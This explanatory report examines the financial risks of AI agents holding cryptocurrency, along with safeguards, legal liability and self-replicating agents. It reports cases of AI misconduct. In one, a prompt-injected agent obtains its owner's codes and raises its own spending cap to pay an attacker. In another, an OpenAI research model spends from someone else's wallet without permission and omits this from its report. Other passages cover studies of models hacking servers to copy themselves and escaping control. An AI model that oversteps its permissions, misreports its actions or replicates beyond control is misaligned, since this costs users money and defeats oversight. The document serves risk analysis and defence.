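When an agent sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address, even a lead agent that notices within seconds usually can't get the money back unless the recipient returns it. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot mistakenly sent 250,000 dollars instead of a small tip.

### Autonomy, anonymity and automaticity

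In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2026) argue that cryptocurrency lets agents cause harm in ways that a bank account does not. They imagine an agent whose principal tells it to increase its holdings. The agent then launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

It may be impossible to stop an autonomous agent that acts on a blockchain. A blockchain accepts any valid transaction, including suspicious payments that a bank could refuse. If an agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, nobody can delete the contract, so it could keep taking people's money even after someone switches the agent off.

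Blockchain addresses need not name anyone, so investigators may be unable to link a harmful scheme to the agent that wrote it, or even to tell whether an agent or a person wrote it. This anonymity would also make it hard to count how often agents cause such harm.

A contract on a blockchain pays automatically as soon as someone meets its conditions, so a dealer in stolen passwords who has little reason to trust an unknown agent may still trust a contract that already holds the payment. The contract could keep attracting criminals long after the agent stops running.

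Marino and Juels argue from the properties of blockchains and report no experiments, so their paper shows what could happen but not how often. They also overstate some of those properties. For example, they write that "accounts can never be frozen", but later acknowledge that the issuers of major stablecoins can freeze funds.

### Who can freeze or undo a transfer

Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, can block an address from moving their tokens, and Allen and colleagues note that both do this in response to sanctions requests. Most x402 payments use stablecoins, so an agent's ordinary purchases are often less final than a transfer of ether.

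Freezing stolen tokens stops the thief from spending them but does not by itself return them to the victim. The issuer also has to freeze them before the thief swaps them for ether, which no issuer can freeze. An automated thief could make the swap within seconds, while the issuer is still waiting for evidence. And an issuer is unlikely to investigate a five-cent fraud, even if the same fraud has hit thousands of agents.

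Exchanges can block withdrawals when stolen money reaches them, and many must identify their customers. These measures can catch a thief who wants to convert tokens into ordinary currency. Marino and Juels point out that some exchanges enforce identity rules poorly, and that a growing number of sellers accept stablecoins directly.

A contract's author can include an "escape hatch" that lets someone halt the contract, but only before deploying it. Users then have to trust whoever controls the hatch. In rare cases, the operators of a blockchain's computers can agree to undo past transactions, and those on Ethereum have done so at least once. They are very unlikely to do so for a principal whose agent overpaid for a token.

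### Caps, rate limits and lists of payees

Preventing a bad payment is therefore much more reliable than trying to reverse one. Ratings don't help enough, because an agent usually has to harm someone before it gets a bad rating. The main alternatives to ratings work at different times.

| Safeguard | Who operates it | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The principal, through a wallet company or smart contract | Losses above a set amount | Bad payments below the cap | Blocks some large, legitimate purchases |
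| Rate limit | The wallet company or platform | Rapid losses | Slow theft | Delays urgent trades |
| List of allowed payees | The principal | Payments to unknown addresses | Fraud by an approved seller | Someone has to approve each new seller |
| Circuit breaker | The wallet company, platform or smart contract | Further losses after an alarm | Losses before the alarm | False alarms block legitimate payments |
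| Message records and provenance logs | Each company whose systems the agents use | Repeat failures, once someone finds the cause | Messages on other companies' systems | Storage, staff time and privacy |

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) proves, within its model of wallet permissions, that a safe permission has to restrict the recipient, the total amount and the time. Suppose a principal lets an agent spend up to five dollars per risk report and sets no other limit. The money could go to a thief, the agent could buy a thousand reports, and someone could use the permission months later. The paper's software can check these limits in microseconds, but wallet companies and x402 facilitators would have to adopt it.

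Some wallets, such as Circle Agent Wallets, already let an owner set a daily spending limit and use one-time codes to confirm changes to it. *I-HITL* (2026), by researchers from Cornell Tech and Yale, showed that an agent with access to its owner's email could obtain the codes and raise the limit itself. The researchers asked the agent only to summarise the email, which included a prompt injection. In some settings, the agent raised its 10-dollar limit and paid the attacker 1,000 dollars. Nine of the ten frontier models tested bypassed their users' limits, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

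A cap is therefore only as strong as the process for changing it. *I-HITL* proposes a human approval step that an agent cannot remove, and a stricter version that works even if the human tries to delegate approval to the agent. The stricter version would be useful because people tire of approving routine payments. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, ties each approval to one exact action and makes it expire. If an agent's wallet followed the same rule, the agent could not reuse its owner's approval to buy a five-cent report to buy something else.

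Caps also do little to prevent waste. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions with live data. The agents paid in real USDC. Nine models fell for a dishonest seller at least once, and 79 percent of these incidents involved a repeat charge or a charge above the listed price. A wallet could catch many such charges by comparing each payment with the order and the price list.

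Researchers at the company BlockRun estimated that Claude Fable 5.2 wasted $21 of every $100 and GPT-6 Luna about $71. These figures measure poor value more than theft, because they count as waste the whole cost of a failed payment task and part of the cost of an incomplete research answer.

A list of allowed payees can stop redirected payments, but it helps less with trading, because an agent can use an approved market maker to buy a worthless token.

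### Two hundred agents and one fault

Suppose 200 agents have different principals but use the same wallet service, and each has a daily cap of 100 dollars. A fault in a shared data feed makes all of them pay the same thief. They lose

200 × 100 = 20,000 dollars

in one day, although every cap works as intended. If the caps reset at midnight, a fault that starts a few minutes earlier could take 40,000 dollars by a few minutes past.

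A rate limit would slow the losses. If each agent can spend only 10 dollars an hour, the group loses 2,000 dollars in the first hour, and someone who notices by then can save the remaining 18,000. But limiting the group's total loss still requires a cap on the group's combined spending, in addition to the limit on each agent.

A group cap is hard to set because the agents' legitimate spending may also rise together. Say each agent normally spends 10 dollars a day, with a standard deviation *s* of 10 dollars. For *N* agents with correlation ρ, the earlier formula for correlated traders gives the group's total a standard deviation of

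*s* × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ).

The group spends 2,000 dollars on an average day. If the agents spend independently, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 141 dollars, and a group cap of 2,500 dollars would almost never block legitimate purchases. If the correlation between agents' spending is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 647 dollars. Assuming daily totals follow a bell curve, the same cap would block legitimate purchases on about one day in five. A cap of 4,300 dollars would rarely block them and would still prevent more than three quarters of the 20,000-dollar loss.

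*AgentBank* (2026) proposes a bank that runs as a smart contract, where agents draw on pooled money under limits that the blockchain enforces. A conventional rule says that the reserves such a pool needs grow with the square root of the number of agents. The paper finds that this rule underestimates the reserves needed when many agents want money at once. Even after allowing for this correlated demand, it estimates that pooling would leave 52 to 77 percent less money idle than separate wallets would.

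Small individual accounts can add up to a large shared risk. Robinhood's agentic trading accounts held more than 100 million dollars by July 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026). There were nearly 100,000 accounts, so the average balance was roughly 1,000 dollars. A fault that cost each owner 50 dollars might seem minor to them, but the losses would total about 5 million dollars.

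Whether anyone can impose a group cap depends on who governs the agents. A company can cap its own agents. Reid and colleagues place systems in which several organisations agree on rules between that case and open environments. A marketplace of this kind could cap its members' agents. On an open blockchain, the agents may use different wallets, and perhaps nobody knows that they depend on the same feed. Making the agents less alike would reduce the chance of a shared fault, but would not limit the loss if one occurred.

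### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker suspends an agent's permission to spend. Allen and colleagues suggest triggering it when the agent spends unusually fast or departs from what it was supposed to do. They compare it to the trading halts that exchanges use when prices move sharply.

In the example, the 200 agents together normally spend about 83 dollars an hour. Suppose the wallet service has a circuit breaker that pauses the whole group once it spends 500 dollars within an hour. If the bad payments arrive one at a time, the thief gets about 500 dollars. If every agent sends 10 dollars before the service reacts, the thief gets 2,000 dollars. Without a limit on each payment, the agents could send all 20,000 dollars within a few seconds, before the breaker trips. The breaker works best with a rate limit, just as a hop limit on messages works best with a limit on how many messages an agent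 can send.

The circuit breaker has to be outside the model, because a prompt injection that makes an agent pay a thief could also make it ignore an alarm. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* recommends a separate kill switch for this reason.

Stopping an agent can be expensive, too. If the price of ether is falling, an agent may need to repay part of a loan quickly to prevent a liquidation. That burst of spending could trip the breaker and make the principal lose the collateral. An attacker might also trip it deliberately to keep a rival out of the market. A better design would block payments to new addresses but let the agent repay existing debts.

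*Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives its breaker some more useful triggers. The breaker stops an agent after repeated failed repairs, repeated attempts at a forbidden action, or a change that does not improve the original problem, and then hands the case to a person. An agent that tries ten times to pay an unapproved address probably has a problem, even if the wallet blocks every payment.

These proposals for wallets have no measured results. The nearest evidence comes from other settings. A trading halt kept agents from deepening the crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation, and action limits stopped Microsoft's worm after it had reached all six agents. Allen and colleagues list as an open question which kinds of harm a monitor could reliably prevent on a blockchain.

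### Tracing a payment to its cause

If a faulty data feed causes 200 agents to pay a thief, the ledger records 200 transfers to one address but not the feed. A provenance log would link each payment to the data, messages and rules that led to it, so an investigator could find the feed and warn its other users.

Algithami proposes a standard "Policy Decision Record" that would show how a wallet applied its rules to a transaction. The record could show why the wallet allowed a payment, but not why the agent requested it. Gong recommends combining private logs with commitments on a blockchain. A company could publish a short digital fingerprint of each log and keep the contents private. If someone later altered the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint, but a match does not prove that the original log was complete or true.

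A recent case at OpenAI shows that logs are valuable but can come late. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal research model that needed to run a trading app on the Sepolia test network but had no money for the fees and no permission to spend any. On 26 June 2026, the model found somebody else's funded account by checking 362 addresses whose recovery phrases were public, and it used that account to pay the fees.

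The model left the unauthorised spending out of its final report. OpenAI's logs contained the spending and the model's reasoning, in which it considered whether it had permission and decided that the payment was acceptable because the tokens had no cash value. But OpenAI did not find the incident until an audit on 25 September, 13 weeks later, a delay that would have given a thief plenty of time to move real ether.

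OpenAI now monitors all model activity and alerts its security staff immediately if a model goes online without permission. It can do this because it controls the whole system. When an investigator needs records from several companies, sharing them could expose private details to more people. A reasonable compromise would be for each company to keep its own logs and disclose only the entries connected to a disputed payment, but this would be slow and would fail if one company kept no records.

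### Agents that nobody can switch off

Stopping an agent's payments may not stop the agent. Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents". Someone might build one on purpose, or an ordinary agent might become one by escaping its sandbox and copying itself onto other machines.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents. Spore.fun runs on a blockchain secured by trusted hardware, which can seal an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract them or sign a payment. The machine's owner can presumably still unplug it, but that would not recover the money in the agent's wallet.

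An independent agent also has to pay its way. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that some model providers and cloud services accept cryptocurrency, which helps an agent that cannot open a bank account. If the agent earns *r* dollars a day, spends *c* and needs *B* to set up a copy, it can afford one after

*B* / (*r* − *c*) days.

An agent that earns 12 dollars a day and spends 10 would take 30 days to save the 60 dollars it needs to copy itself. If its income falls below 10 dollars a day, it eventually runs out of money. Few agents seem to earn that much, judging by the x402 income that researchers traced on Base. Some of Spore.fun's agents have died out under market pressure.

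An agent could avoid these costs by copying itself onto other people's machines. The current version of the IC3 survey, from August 2026, states that replication onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". It bases this on a 2025 benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which divides replication into 20 evaluations with 86 tasks. Models could do many of the steps, such as starting a rented server, but not the whole sequence. They had particular trouble with identity checks.

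That assessment was already out of date. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that models had broken into vulnerable servers, installed working copies of themselves and had the copies repeat the process. From a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines on three continents, using a different security flaw each time. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent for Opus 4 less than a year earlier. Breaking into a server also avoids the identity checks that had stopped models from renting one.

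In October, two Anthropic researchers extended this to cheap household devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). They found that a small model could set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, which left out some security steps, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

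Copies on household devices might take days to double. With a doubling time of three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month if all survived. That leaves some time to respond, but there would be no central machine to switch off. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered the threat less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords.

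These experiments make unstoppable agents more plausible, but such an agent would need more than the ability to copy itself. The owner of a hacked machine can still remove the agent, and a rented server shuts down when the agent can no longer pay for it. A stablecoin issuer can also freeze the agent's coins without knowing where its copies are.

### Who answers for an agent's payment

Most agents still have a known principal, even if that person never approved a particular payment. According to Finder, the user is responsible for a trading agent's mistakes. Holding the user responsible is simple, but it can be unfair when a company's software caused the mistake.

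A company that offers agents to the public may also face claims under existing US law. In *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, Klungness and Arruda Rosenthal explain that a customer could sue for negligence if the company managed its agent carelessly, or claim that the product was badly designed or lacked adequate warnings. Misleading claims about an agent's reliability could break consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission expects companies to consider foreseeable misuse when designing a service. A company whose agent raises money from US investors may have to follow securities law, which could matter for agents that issue tokens.

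Klungness and Arruda Rosenthal also advise companies to disclaim warranties and limit their liability in their terms of service. Where courts uphold those terms, users would again bear much of the loss. In the example of 200 agents, each principal lost only 100 dollars, so few would find it worthwhile to sue.

US rules on money transmission apply mainly to intermediaries. In 2013, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) classified exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. Regulation therefore applies mostly where people convert cryptocurrency to or from ordinary money. An agent that pays another agent directly from its own wallet may never make such a conversion.

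FinCEN's 2019 guidance extended the money-transmitter category to anonymising mixers, services that combine many people's coins to hide where they came from. Allen and colleagues connect this guidance to the US prosecution of Roman Storm over the mixer Tornado Cash. The argument in that case depends on whether someone ran a service, not just on who wrote its code. This test is harder to apply when an agent funds, deploys and runs the service, because it is unclear whether the operator is the person who started the agent, the company that hosts it or nobody.

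The EU's main law on crypto markets, the 2023 Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, also focuses on intermediaries. It covers companies that provide crypto services even if part of the service is decentralised, but its preamble excludes fully decentralised services with no intermediary. An agent with a company behind it would therefore be easier to bring under the law than one without. In the UK, the Bank of England officials mentioned earlier have warned about agents that destabilise markets, which is a different problem from deciding who should repay the victim of a single bad transaction.

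The hardest case is an agent with no living or identifiable principal. Allen and colleagues say it is unclear whom the authorities could pursue. They cite proposals to give blockchain systems legal personality, as companies have, or to settle disputes through arbitration written into software. Legal personality would let a victim sue the agent, but winning would help little if the court could not collect. The court might get Circle to freeze the agent's USDC, but no company could freeze ether that the agent held under keys nobody else could use.
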